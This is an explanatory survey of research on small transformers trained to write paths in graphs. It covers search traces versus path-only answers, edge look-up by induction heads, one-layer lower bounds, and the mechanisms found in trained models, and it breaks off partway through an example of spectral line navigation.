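# Path-finding and graph search with written steps in small transformers

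## The task, the model and two ways of writing an answer

Path-finding is the problem of getting from one point in a network to another by following the connections between points. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Since early 2024, several research groups have trained small transformers to solve path-finding problems by writing the route one point at a time, then examined the trained models to learn how they pick each point.

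The task matters because it resembles reasoning. A proof also goes from a starting fact to a goal through steps that someone has to choose. Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, point out that for a simple logic the two problems are the same. The rule "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur" connects one statement to another, and a proof is a path along such connections. How hard each step is for the network depends a good deal on whether it may write only the finished route or also its failed attempts.

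### Graphs, paths and depth-first search

A directed graph consists of nodes and one-way edges. The edge 1→2 leads from node 1 to node 2, which makes 2 a child of 1. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next. A node is reachable from any node that has a path to it.

Two small graphs serve as examples throughout. Graph A has the edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 1→5, 5→6 and 6→7, with start 1 and goal 7. It is a star graph with two arms leaving the start, each four nodes long including the start. Graph B has the edges 1→2, 1→3 and 3→4, with start 1 and goal 4. Node 2 is a dead end.

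The transformer receives each graph as a list of edges, without the drawing that would let a person see the answer at once. Researchers usually shuffle the edges, so the list for graph A might read 5→6, 1→2, 3→4, 6→7, 1→5, 2→3. The exact format varies. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026), each edge in the prompt consists of three symbols (its two nodes and a marker that closes the edge), and the last edge is followed by the goal, a marker that opens the answer, and the start node.

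Depth-first search (DFS) is a standard procedure for finding a path in such a graph. The search moves from the current node to any unvisited child and marks that child as visited. If there is none, it goes back to the node from which it first entered the current one. It stops when it reaches the goal, or when it is back at the start and the start has no unvisited children. The visited marks keep the search from following a loop in the graph endlessly.

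### What the transformer does with the edge list

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. The network first turns each symbol, or token, and its position into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Every layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions, and usually a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. In the graph task, each node name is one token.

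Attention works like a look-up in a table. Each position computes a query, a key and a value from its current vector. The network compares the query of one position with the keys of the others by taking dot products, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and returns the average of the values under those weights:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

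Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions. The softmax function produces the weights. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the dimension of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large.

Suppose three positions hold the keys 2, 3 and 5 and the values 3, 4 and 6, one position for each of the edges 2→3, 3→4 and 5→6. A query for 5 arrives. If the trained weights give a matching key a score of 10 and any other key a score of 0, the third position receives more than 99.9% of the weight, and the output is almost exactly the value 6. That is an edge look-up. (A real network must first bring the two ends of an edge together at one position, which takes some work of its own.)

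A layer can run several such look-ups in parallel, each in its own attention head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where a head reads is separable from what it copies from there, so anyone analyzing a trained network can study the two one at a time.

Most language models also have a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity so that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. This is a handicap when the edge list is shuffled, because the token for an early edge cannot attend to the edges listed after it, and only the positions after the list can attend to all of it. Kim, He and colleagues removed the mask from their main model for this reason.

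A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces a probability for each possible next token. To generate an answer, the network picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and runs again on the longer sequence. The new token is a written node, which later passes can read by attention like any other part of the input. Within a single pass, the number of layers limits how many look-ups can build on one another, because an attention head can only use what earlier layers have computed.

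### Two ways of writing the answer

The path-only answer contains just the nodes on the route, which for graph A are 1, 5, 6, 7. After the network writes 5, it needs only two edge look-ups, because a single edge leaves 5 and a single edge leaves 6. Choosing 5 is harder. Two edges leave the start, and the pairs 1→2 and 1→5 don't show which one leads to the goal. That is clear only from the far ends of the two arms, where one has 4 and the other has the goal.

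This distance is the lookahead. Kim, He and colleagues define it as the length of the correct path or of the longest alternative that branches off at the start, whichever is shorter. It is 3 edges for graph A and 1 for graph B, where node 2 can be ruled out because no edge leaves it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a way to avoid the choice in graph A by starting at the goal and following the edges in reverse, from 7 to 6 to 5 to 1, without meeting a fork. But whether the network works forwards or backwards, it has to finish the computation in one forward pass, before it writes its first move.

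The search trace records every node the search visits, including dead ends and returns to earlier nodes. For graph B, the trace can be 1, 2, 1, 3, 4. The start node is given in both formats, so the comparison begins with the second token.

| Answer for graph B | Token | What the network needs in order to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Path-only | 3 | Lookahead: it must reject 2 before writing anything |
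| Path-only | 4 | Edge look-up from 3 |
| Search trace | 2 | Edge look-up from 1; either child will do |
| Search trace | 1 | A check that 2 has no unvisited child, and memory of where the search came from |
| Search trace | 3 | Edge look-up from 1, and memory that 2 has had its turn |
| Search trace | 4 | Edge look-up from 3 |

No token in the trace requires lookahead. The network needs no extra storage to keep track of visited nodes, because they are already in the output. Using this record is harder than following a single edge, though, because the network has to find the current node's children and leave out those it has already written.

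Backtracking also requires finding the right earlier token. In graph A, a search that enters the wrong arm first produces 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, 6, 7. After writing 3 for the second time, the network must return to 2, the token before the first 3, rather than to 4, the token before the second.

Writing a trace makes the answer longer, ten tokens here instead of four. The search enters each node once and leaves it at most once, so a graph of N nodes never needs more than 2N − 1 written nodes. A trace can also happen to avoid wrong turns. The sequence 1, 3, 4 is a valid depth-first search of graph B, and when Kim, He and colleagues test a model on the next step of a search, they accept any step that some valid trace would contain. A network that writes traces is therefore free to look ahead but doesn't need to.

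### Training on correct answers, generating from its own

Researchers usually train these networks by teacher forcing. For a prompt $p$ with the correct answer $r_1, r_2, \dots$, training adjusts the weights so as to increase

$$\sum_i \log P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}),$$

the log-probability of each correct token given the correct tokens before it. Take graph A and the answer 1, 5, 6, 7. The network has to predict 5 after 1, then 6 after 1, 5, and then 7 after 1, 5, 6. Even if it would have put 2 in second place, the next exercise still hands it the 5. With a causal mask, one forward pass over the whole correct answer covers all three exercises at once, which makes the method fast.

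After training, the network is no longer given the correct earlier steps. If it writes 2, it must continue from 2, and it will probably go on to 3 and 4. Each of those moves follows a real edge, but the route ends at the wrong place.

Scores from the two settings can therefore differ widely. A network that guesses between the two arms of graph A but follows edges perfectly gets about 83% of its tokens right under teacher forcing (two of every three are always right, and the third is right half the time), but only half of its routes. Small errors also add up over long outputs. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's example, a 1% chance of error per token gives more than an 86% chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens. Their main concern is that teacher forcing may keep a network from ever learning the difficult first choice.

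### What theorists had shown by 2023

By the end of 2023 there were proofs that written steps let a transformer of fixed depth compute things that it could not compute in one forward pass. A single pass is limited because the number of layers, and therefore of sequential stages, stays the same however long the input is. Theorists place such networks, if their numerical precision is realistic, in a class called TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Deciding whether one node of a directed graph is reachable from another appears to lie outside TC⁰, but this depends on a conjecture about complexity classes that most experts believe and nobody has proved.

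Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic and linear equations instead of graphs. They proved, under a conjecture of the same kind, that no transformer of fixed depth can give the answers directly for inputs of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. They also constructed transformers that solve these problems by writing out the intermediate steps. Five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, and the width does not depend on the length of the problem. They argue that this works because each written token goes back in as input, so the "effective depth" of the computation grows with the number of steps while the network stays the same.

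*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes, relative to the input length $n$. About $\log n$ steps add little, and under the usual conjectures the transformer still cannot solve reachability in directed graphs. On the order of $n^2$ steps are enough to solve it by depth-first search, and Merrill and Sabharwal thought that fewer might be enough. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the paper's construction, each written token records one change to the memory of a simulated machine, and attention retrieves the latest change at the location the machine is reading. The visited nodes in a search trace record the progress of the search in much the same way.

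These results favour the search trace over the path-only answer. A path-only answer also has several tokens, but in a star graph the only hard token comes first, before the model has written any useful steps. However, the limit on a single pass concerns graphs of unbounded size, so it does not rule out a six-layer network choosing correctly on a forty-node graph. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) also cites a later proof that depth growing with the logarithm of the input size is enough for reachability.

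### Why a proof that weights exist is not enough

In a proof of this kind, a theorist picks the weights, whereas training starts with random weights and changes them step by step to improve predictions on the training examples. Training may never reach the right weights, even if they exist. It can get stuck, or settle on other weights that predict the training answers almost as well but follow a rule that fails on other examples.

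Merrill and Sabharwal say that their positive results do not imply that transformers can learn to use written steps well. Their construction also assumes an idealised form of attention and a modified normalisation step, so it does not describe a standard network exactly. Their negative results do limit what transformers can learn, because training cannot find a solution if no setting of the weights provides one.

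Feng and colleagues ran experiments alongside their proofs, training transformers on two mathematical tasks and two other problems with a million examples per dataset. Three-layer models trained on written steps came close to perfect accuracy, while models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60%. However, every training example with steps spelled out a complete solution, and none of the four tasks was graph search.

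### Why small models and made-up graphs

Graph search suits such experiments because a program can generate as many problems as needed and compute the correct answers. Kim, He and colleagues trained one set of models on 883 million examples with graphs of up to 41 nodes, and removed any training example that also appeared in the test set. It is far harder to know whether a test problem appeared in the training data when that data is text from the internet.

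Researchers can also control the difficulty of generated graphs, but only if they design the generator carefully. When Kim, He and colleagues drew random graphs in the simplest way, most had a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a model trained on them did badly on graphs with larger lookaheads. They had to write a separate generator that produced every lookahead equally often.

The models are small so that people can inspect them. The main one in that study had six layers with one attention head each and internal vectors of size 16, and every node name had its own coordinate in the input to make the weights easier to trace. Elhage and colleagues had earlier studied even smaller networks, with one or two layers and no feed-forward parts, when GPT-3 had 96 layers. They hoped to find simple patterns that would recur in larger models. A mechanism found in a six-layer network is a hypothesis about large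 language models and has to be tested in them separately.

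## How attention looks up the next edge from the last written node

Edge look-up is a special case of the induction head, a circuit that continues patterns that occurred earlier in a text. Interpretability researchers first found this circuit in small language models.

### The induction head

If B followed A earlier in a text and A now appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. After a mention of San Francisco, for example, the next "San" makes "Francisco" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of B also contains a record of A. The later head, which is the induction head, forms a query from the current A, finds the position whose record matches, and copies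 B from there.

This mechanism is hard to trace through the weights of large models, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one and raise the scores of the tokens it attends to. Random tokens make this a strict test because the model cannot have learned from its training text which of them go together. The rule works for any pair of tokens, as a graph task requires, since the edges change from prompt to prompt.

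The evidence is strongest for small models. When Olsson and colleagues switched off the induction heads of small attention-only models, the models lost much of their ability to use earlier tokens to predict later ones. They describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. Later experiments added causal tests. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off induction heads reduced the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other randomly chosen heads had little or no effect.

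*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested how the first-layer heads contributed to the output of a two-layer model that solved its task with 99.99% accuracy. Removing the direct route from these heads to the output, while leaving their input to the second layer intact, reduced accuracy to 99.98%. By the end of training, then, the first-layer heads mattered almost entirely through their effect on the second layer.

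### From repeated pairs to edges

An induction head can look up the next node in an edge list. If the last written node is 5 and the list contains the edge 5→6, the head predicts 6 because 6 came right after the earlier 5. Ma and Sojoudi work out the weights for a two-layer circuit that does this.

Their first layer has to reach back exactly one position, whatever tokens are there. Each position $i$ therefore carries two extra numbers, $\cos(i\alpha)$ and $\sin(i\alpha)$, which mark a point on a circle. The point moves on by a small angle $\alpha$ with every position. The query turns its own point back by one step, so the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

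$$\beta\cos\big((j-i+1)\alpha\big),$$

which is highest at $j=i-1$, the preceding token. Because the angle is small, neighbouring positions have almost the same cosine, and the factor $\beta$ has to be large to separate them. For graph A, with room left for a full search trace, the paper's formula makes $\alpha$ about 1.3 degrees. Putting the preceding token 10 points ahead of its neighbours then takes a $\beta$ of about 37,000. A trained network may well copy in some other way. A threshold after the attention step removes the small leftovers from other positions.

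In this example, the edges of graph A are in the order 5→6, 1→2, 3→4, 6→7, 1→5, 2→3. Each node has a one-hot vector of seven numbers, with a 1 in the node's own place and 0 everywhere else. Node 5's vector is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the nodes are the same and 0 if they differ. After the first layer, the position of each edge's target holds two of these vectors, one for the target and one for the copied source.

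Suppose the network has written 1 and 5. In the second layer, the position of the written 5 issues a query for 5. The copied sources act as keys and the targets as values. If the weights multiply every dot product by 10, the scores are as follows, with those for a written 1 alongside:

| Edge | Key (copied source) | Value (target) | Score when 5 is the last written node | Score when 1 is the last written node |
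|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5→6 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 1→2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3→4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6→7 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1→5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2→3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For the written 5, the softmax over these six scores gives the edge 5→6 a weight of

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+5}\approx 0.9998.$$

The output is therefore very close to (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), the vector for 6, and the network writes 6. In the next forward pass, 6 is the last written node. Its query matches the edge 6→7, so the network writes 7. The network uses the same weights for both steps, and they would still work if every node had a different name.

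The table omits the other prompt tokens, including the one after the 5 in 1→5. The first layer copies that 5 into the next position, so the query matches that position as strongly as the correct one. In Ma and Sojoudi's format, the next token is the marker that closes the edge. The marker has no node of its own, so its value is zero and it adds nothing to the output. Without closing markers, the next token would be the 2 of the edge 2→3, and the look-up would return 2 as readily as 6. A network with that format needs another way to tell sources from targets. Some researchers avoid the problem by using two tokens for each node, one for its role as a source and one for its role as a target.

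### When two edges match

At the start of graph A, the last written node is 1, and both 1→2 and 1→5 score 10, so each gets just under half of the weight. The output has about 0.5 in both the second and fifth positions, which leaves nodes 2 and 5 tied. A larger multiplier doesn't break the tie, because it raises both scores by the same amount.

This calculation doesn't use the goal. If the goal in the prompt were 4 instead of 7, the correct next node would be 2 instead of 5, but every score in the table would stay the same. Some other part of the network has to supply information about the goal, for instance by tracing edges backward from it.

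In a search trace, the network can pick either child first, as long as it doesn't pick the same one again when it returns to node 1. Ma and Sojoudi's second layer prevents this by subtracting the nodes already in the output. In a path-only answer, the choice of child matters, but only at the leading node (the first one after the start). Under teacher forcing, look-up alone gets every later token right, so the network may learn it as a shortcut during training.

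### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer network, the key and value at each position depend only on the token there and its position in the sequence. The query from a written 5 can match the 5 in the edge 5→6, but the only node encoded in the value there is 5. The 6 is at the next position, where the key and value contain no information about the 5 before it. Because the edges are in random order, the query can't find the 6 by its position either.

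A very wide network with a powerful enough feed-forward part could get around this by brute force, carrying the whole edge list to the last position, with each edge in its own coordinates, and searching it there. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a one-layer network needs a width on this scale, up to factors of the number of heads and the precision of its numbers.

They use a task that strips path-finding down to a single look-up, the unique outgoing-child task. The prompt lists the $M$ edges of a directed graph and ends with a query node $q$. Exactly one edge leaves $q$, and the network must output the node at its other end. The theorem states that any one-layer transformer that gets every such prompt right must satisfy

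$$H \times d \times p = \Omega(M),$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the width of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits in each number. The symbol $\Omega(M)$ means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $M$. A graph with $N$ nodes can have on the order of $N^2$ edges, so in the worst case the product must grow with $N^2$. With two layers, a fixed number of heads, a width proportional to $N$ and about $\log N$ bits are enough, for a product on the order of $N\log N$.

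The proof relies on a puzzle called INDEX. Alice has a string of $M$ bits, and Bob has a number from 1 to $M$. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing his number, and Bob must then name the bit at that position. Her message must contain at least $M$ bits, because with a shorter message, two different strings would lead to the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them at a position where they differ.

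To turn this into an edge list, Ma and Sojoudi use one edge for each bit. Alice fills in the target of each edge, choosing between two possible targets to encode a 0 or a 1. Bob fills in the sources and gives the source $q$ only to the edge whose bit he wants. The network answers with the target of that edge, from which Bob can read the bit.

At the last position, each attention head computes a weighted sum over the whole prompt. In a one-layer network, Alice can calculate the targets' share of this sum by herself, because their keys and values don't depend on the sources beside them and the query is always $q$. She sends this share to Bob, using about $d \times p$ bits per head. Bob adds the share from the other tokens and completes the calculation. The full message of roughly $H \times d \times p$ bits lets Bob recover any one of $M$ bits, so it cannot be much shorter than $M$ bits.

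With a second layer, Alice can no longer do her part alone. The first layer has copied the sources into the target positions, so the keys there depend on what Bob chose.

An ordinary graph can't contain the same edge twice, so the proof must also keep all $M$ edges distinct. Ma and Sojoudi place them on a square grid, where the row fixes the usual source and the column fixes the pair of possible targets. This takes only about $3\sqrt{M}$ nodes, which gives the $N^2$ bound for graphs with many edges.

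Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, had already used INDEX to prove a similar result for induction heads. In a one-layer transformer that solves the task on inputs of $n$ tokens, the product of the number of heads, width and precision must grow at least in proportion to $n$, even with only three symbols. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, fixed width and about $\log n$ bits of precision.

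The graph bound concerns width, or more exactly how many bits one attention layer can deliver to a single position, not parameter count or running time. Ma and Sojoudi point out that their two-layer network also has matrices with on the order of $N^2$ entries, and that any network has to read about $N^2$ tokens on a dense graph. The bound applies only to networks that answer every valid prompt correctly, so it does not rule out a one-layer network that is right most of the time.

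The bound barely constrains models on the small graphs used in many experiments. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write shortest paths in undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes, and found that two-layer models could learn the task while one-layer models could not. A graph with 10 nodes has at most 45 edges, so 45 bits are enough to record which edges are present. The two-layer models used vectors of width 512, which can carry far more than that, so the bound does not explain one-layer failure at that width. Training may have missed a one-layer solution, or choosing a shortest path may need a second layer for other reasons.

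One layer can also be enough when the prompt has no edge list to search. *ALPINE* (2024) examines one-layer, single-head models that learned a graph's edges during training and recall them from their weights. Their attention goes mainly to the goal, and a matrix computed from their weights shows which nodes are adjacent to the current one.

### Evidence from trained models

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence that a trained network performs the copying step, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They trained a six-layer model with one head per layer on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes. It wrote the full path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

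Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to identify a whole edge from the vector at one position, show what the first layer does. At the position of an edge's target, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the position of the source, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because the causal mask blocks attention from the source to the target that follows it.

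A probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. In this model, later layers seem to use the copied sources, though in the opposite direction. Their heads match a node against the targets and return the source, which leads from the goal back towards the root. Brinkmann and colleagues supported this account with causal tests, swapping head outputs between trees.

Cohen and colleagues found a closer parallel to look-up from the last written node. In the second layer of their models, one kind of head attends to the markers of edges that contain the current node, which can be at either end because the graphs are undirected. The head gives less weight to the edge the path just used, which may help the model avoid turning back. Another kind of head attends to edges that contain the goal. The researchers identified both kinds by inspecting attention maps for paths of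 at least four nodes. These maps show where a head attends, but they don't establish that the output depends on the information there.

In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch, with five layers and vectors of width 96 in the main experiments. The prompts contained subgraphs of at most 10 nodes, all taken from one larger "backbone" graph. The path-finding model reached 99% accuracy with a backbone of 50 nodes and 96% with one of 3,000.

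The method comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the feed-forward parts of a network, whose individual units are hard to interpret, with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a second network trained to reproduce the feed-forward outputs with only a few units active at a time. One can then calculate how much each unit and input token contributes to the output for a given prompt, and draw the largest contributions as a diagram.

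In one example from Dai and colleagues, the start is 4, the goal is 7 and the correct path is 4, 5, 7. When the model is about to write 5, the diagram shows the edges (4,5) and (5,7) merged into one representation, which they call token merging. They also counted how often the tokens the method picked out were relevant to the prediction. In path-finding on graphs of density 0.4, many relevant edges appeared in layers 1 and 2. At density 0.6, layer 3 played a larger part.

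Merging the two ends of an edge fits the account of look-up, but the model also joins (4,5) to (5,7), and a look-up from node 4 needs only (4,5). The edge (5,7) connects node 5 to the goal, so the merged representation contains what the model would need to choose 5 over another child of 4. It is less certain that the model actually chooses this way.

As Ameisen and colleagues explain, the method holds the attention pattern fixed, so a diagram shows what information moved between positions but not why attention went there. This leaves out the match between a query and a key, the part of the circuit that matters most for edge look-up. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that the replacement network may work differently from the original, so they change the units they have identified and check whether the rest of the network responds as the diagram predicts. Dai and colleagues report diagrams and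 counts but no such interventions. Their results show that a representation of the two edges is associated with the right answer, but not that the model needs it.

Memory is another possible explanation, because every training prompt came from the same backbone graph. The models could predict a node's neighbours from its name alone. With a 10-node backbone, a model learned to find paths in the full graph before it learned to keep to the edges in the prompt. With a 50-node backbone, some of the paths that a model wrote during training used backbone edges that were missing from the prompt. The link between (4,5) and (5,7) could therefore come partly from the weights, as in the one-layer models that store a whole graph. Cohen and colleagues guarded against this by renaming the nodes in every sample and testing only on graphs outside the training set. A comparable check for the models of Dai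 and colleagues would be to put an edge in the prompt that the backbone lacks, and see whether the merged representation and the answer change.

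## 2024 to 2025: how trained models choose among outgoing edges

When two edges leave the current node, looking up edges isn't enough to choose between them, so a network also has to use the goal. In 2024 and 2025, researchers analysed models that write only the path as their answer and found quite different ways of doing this. One model traces the route back from the goal within each forward pass. Others seem to compare distances between vectors, or rely on a record built up in training of which nodes come before which goals.

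### Climbing from the goal

The tree model that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed in February 2024 has six layers of width 128 and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt contains the 15 edges of a binary tree, a leaf as the goal and the root as the start. The researchers' formula gives about $2\times10^{20}$ possible trees, so the model's 99.7% accuracy on unseen trees can hardly come from memorising the small fraction used in training.

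In any tree, as in graph A, a route traced backwards from the goal never forks, because no node has more than one incoming edge. For the goal 7 in graph A, the mechanism would work like this:

1. The first layer copies each edge's source to the position of its target. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network will predict the next node. A probe for the goal at that position has an F1 score of 0.03 before this layer and 1.00 after it.
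2. In the second layer, the head at the last position looks for the edge whose target is 7. It finds 6→7 and copies 6.
3. In the third layer, the head looks for the edge whose target is 6. It finds 5→6 and copies 5, which is a child of the start and therefore the right node to write.

Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. They work like induction heads in reverse. Each one climbs one level of the tree and passes its result to the next layer. The first layer only gathers the edges, so a network with $L$ layers can climb at most $L-1$ levels, which is five in this model. The last heads don't always climb. For example, if the root is only four edges above the goal, the head in the sixth layer does something else.

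The researchers could follow this circuit through the weights only as far as the second layer. After that, the feed-forward parts mix the outputs of different heads, and the calculation becomes intractable. For the later layers they relied on causal scrubbing, an intervention that tests whether a component's output stands for exactly what the researchers think it does. If the head in the third layer supplies the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable with the output from any other tree that has the same node in that place. The score for such a swap is

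$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ the loss after the swap, and $L_{\text{random}}$ the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. A result of 1 means that the swap did no harm.

For paths of up to five edges, the score was close to 1 for every head. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still behaved as predicted, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. Those two heads must therefore do something else on longer paths.

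### Paths longer than five edges

A tree with 16 nodes can easily contain a path of more than five edges. The model extends its reach by running partial searches at other positions in the prompt. It uses positions whose tokens no longer matter, such as commas or nodes whose information an earlier layer has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens. At each of these positions the network picks up some node of the tree and climbs from there with the same deduction heads. If the last position holds the route from the goal up to B, and a register token holds the route from B up to A, the network can join the two and move up several levels at once. (The paper calls this path merging, but it is narrower than the search of that name found in December 2024, which joins sets of reachable nodes layer by layer.)

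These partial searches begin without information about the goal, because it comes after the edge list and the causal mask hides it. A register token's position mostly determines which node it starts from. The token at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. The stretches of route that the network prepares may therefore not be useful, and they may not include one that a particular tree needs.

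After the fourth layer, a probe could recover the partial routes from the register tokens with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the network uses these routes, the researchers replaced the vectors at the register tokens with vectors from other trees. This had no effect on the prediction when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five, and a clear effect beyond that, where the partial routes should begin to matter according to the account. However, the predictions did not depend on these routes alone.

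When the climbing heads and the partial routes are not enough, the heads in layers 5 and 6 apply a rule that does not involve the goal. They attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its target and raises the score of its source. Every node already in the path also lowers its own score. Suppose each of these changes is worth one point, and the network has to choose the first step in graph B. The heads then attend only to the edge 3→4.

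| Node | As a source | As a target | Already written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The calculation selects node 3, which is correct because node 2 is a dead end. In graph A, the same calculation gives nodes 2 and 5 one point each, so they stay tied. The rule can only reject children that are leaves. It is still useful in this data because a long path uses most of the 16 nodes, so few remain for side branches.

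Probes support the idea that the last two layers collect this information. At the last position, the F1 score for identifying the current node's children was 0.00 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The score for identifying which of those children are leaves rose from 0.50 after layer 5 to 0.96 after layer 6. The researchers also repeated the scrubbing test but left intact whatever the last two layers read from the edge targets and the register tokens. Most of the model's performance returned, even on long paths. This result shows where the missing information is, but it doesn't separately test the leaf rule.

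The training data contained shuffled edge lists, but the detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens. The results are also limited to trees. In a graph where several edges can enter the same node, a backward search would have to keep track of several candidates at once, which this model never had to learn.

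### A stored measure of distance

In the same month, Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, studied networks that each learn a single graph of 200 nodes from example paths and never receive an edge list. The prompt gives only the goal and the start. The training data include every edge as a path of length one and, in the main experiments, all paths between a fifth of the connected pairs. The test uses pairs of nodes not among the training pairs.

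Most of these networks had two layers. To find the mechanism, the researchers trained a simpler one with a single attention head and no feed-forward part. Its attention was concentrated on the goal and the current node. They then wrote down an algorithm that uses only these two tokens:

1. Take the value vectors of the goal and the current node, $v_g$ and $v_c$.
2. Add them together.
3. Write the node $k$ whose embedding $e_k$ has the largest inner product with the sum.

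In a formula, the next node is

$$\arg\max_k\; e_k\cdot(v_c+v_g)=\arg\max_k\,\big(e_k\cdot v_c+e_k\cdot v_g\big).$$

For this to produce valid paths, the first term must favour nodes that the current node has an edge to, and the second must favour nodes that lead to the goal. Khona and colleagues measured the second term and found that it decreases with the node's distance from the goal. The rule is roughly to move to the neighbour closest to the goal, although the network does not calculate a distance and only the size of the first term limits the choice to neighbours.

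They had arrived at this idea through probability. The chance that $k$ comes next, given the current node $c$ and the goal $g$, satisfies

$$\log P(k\mid c,g)=\log P(g\mid k,c)+\log P(k,c)-\log P(g,c).$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, and the middle term depends on which edges exist. The first term depends on how likely the goal is once the path has reached $k$. If that likelihood falls exponentially with the distance from $k$ to the goal, its logarithm falls linearly, so adding an edge term and a distance term ranks the candidates correctly.

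When the researchers ran the three steps outside the network on 500 new pairs, they got a correct path in 99.8% of cases, compared with 99.6% for the network itself. On 2,000 pairs, more than three quarters of the algorithm's paths were identical to the network's. The algorithm also accounts for a bias the researchers had noticed earlier: the networks wrote shorter paths than the average path in the graph between the same two nodes. It gives higher scores to nodes close to the goal, so it tends to choose shortcuts.

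The two terms also correspond to two kinds of error. A misstep uses an edge that does not exist, while a planning failure is a path that ends at the wrong node. Missteps declined first, and planning failures began to decline only around the 200th training step, so the networks learned which edges exist before they learned which ones lead to the target.

The comparison is good evidence about how the network combines the vectors, because the algorithm takes only those vectors from the network. It is weaker evidence about why the inner products follow distance. Nodes close to a goal also tend to occur more often in training paths to that goal, so the network might be storing how often nodes occur together, and the link to distance might be a side effect.

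Khona and colleagues also tested whether the prompt can influence the choice. They trained networks on ten separate graphs and put example paths in the prompt to show which graphs were linked. The networks followed these links, even in orders missing from the training data, but only for chains of graphs no longer than those seen in training. When the examples included two chains with the same ends, the networks tended to follow the one that came first.

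### Distances worked out from the prompt

In the shortest-path experiments of Cohen and colleagues, every prompt contains a new graph with new node names, so stored distances are of no use. Their two-layer models still reached 99.42% on graphs outside the training set, with paths of up to ten nodes. Backward chaining can't explain this, because two layers would allow only one step up from the goal.

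The algorithm that Cohen and colleagues propose is called Spectral Line Navigation. It assigns coordinates to edges instead of nodes. First it builds the line graph, in which every edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two of these nodes are connected if the edges share an endpoint. It then calculates the normalised Laplacian of the line graph,

$$\bar L=D^{-1/2}(D-A)D^{-1/2},$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix (a table with a 1 for each connected pair) and $D$ a diagonal matrix with the number of connections of each node. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues provide the coordinates. They give similar values to edges that are close together in the graph. Starting from the first node, the algorithm repeats three steps until it reaches the goal:

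1. Collect the edges that touch the current node and the edges that touch the goal.
2. Measure the straight-line distance from every edge in the first group to every edge in the second.
3. Choose the edge in the first group with the smallest such distance, and move to its other end.

Graph A, without its arrows, is a chain that runs from 4 through 1 to 7. A single eigenvector is enough here:

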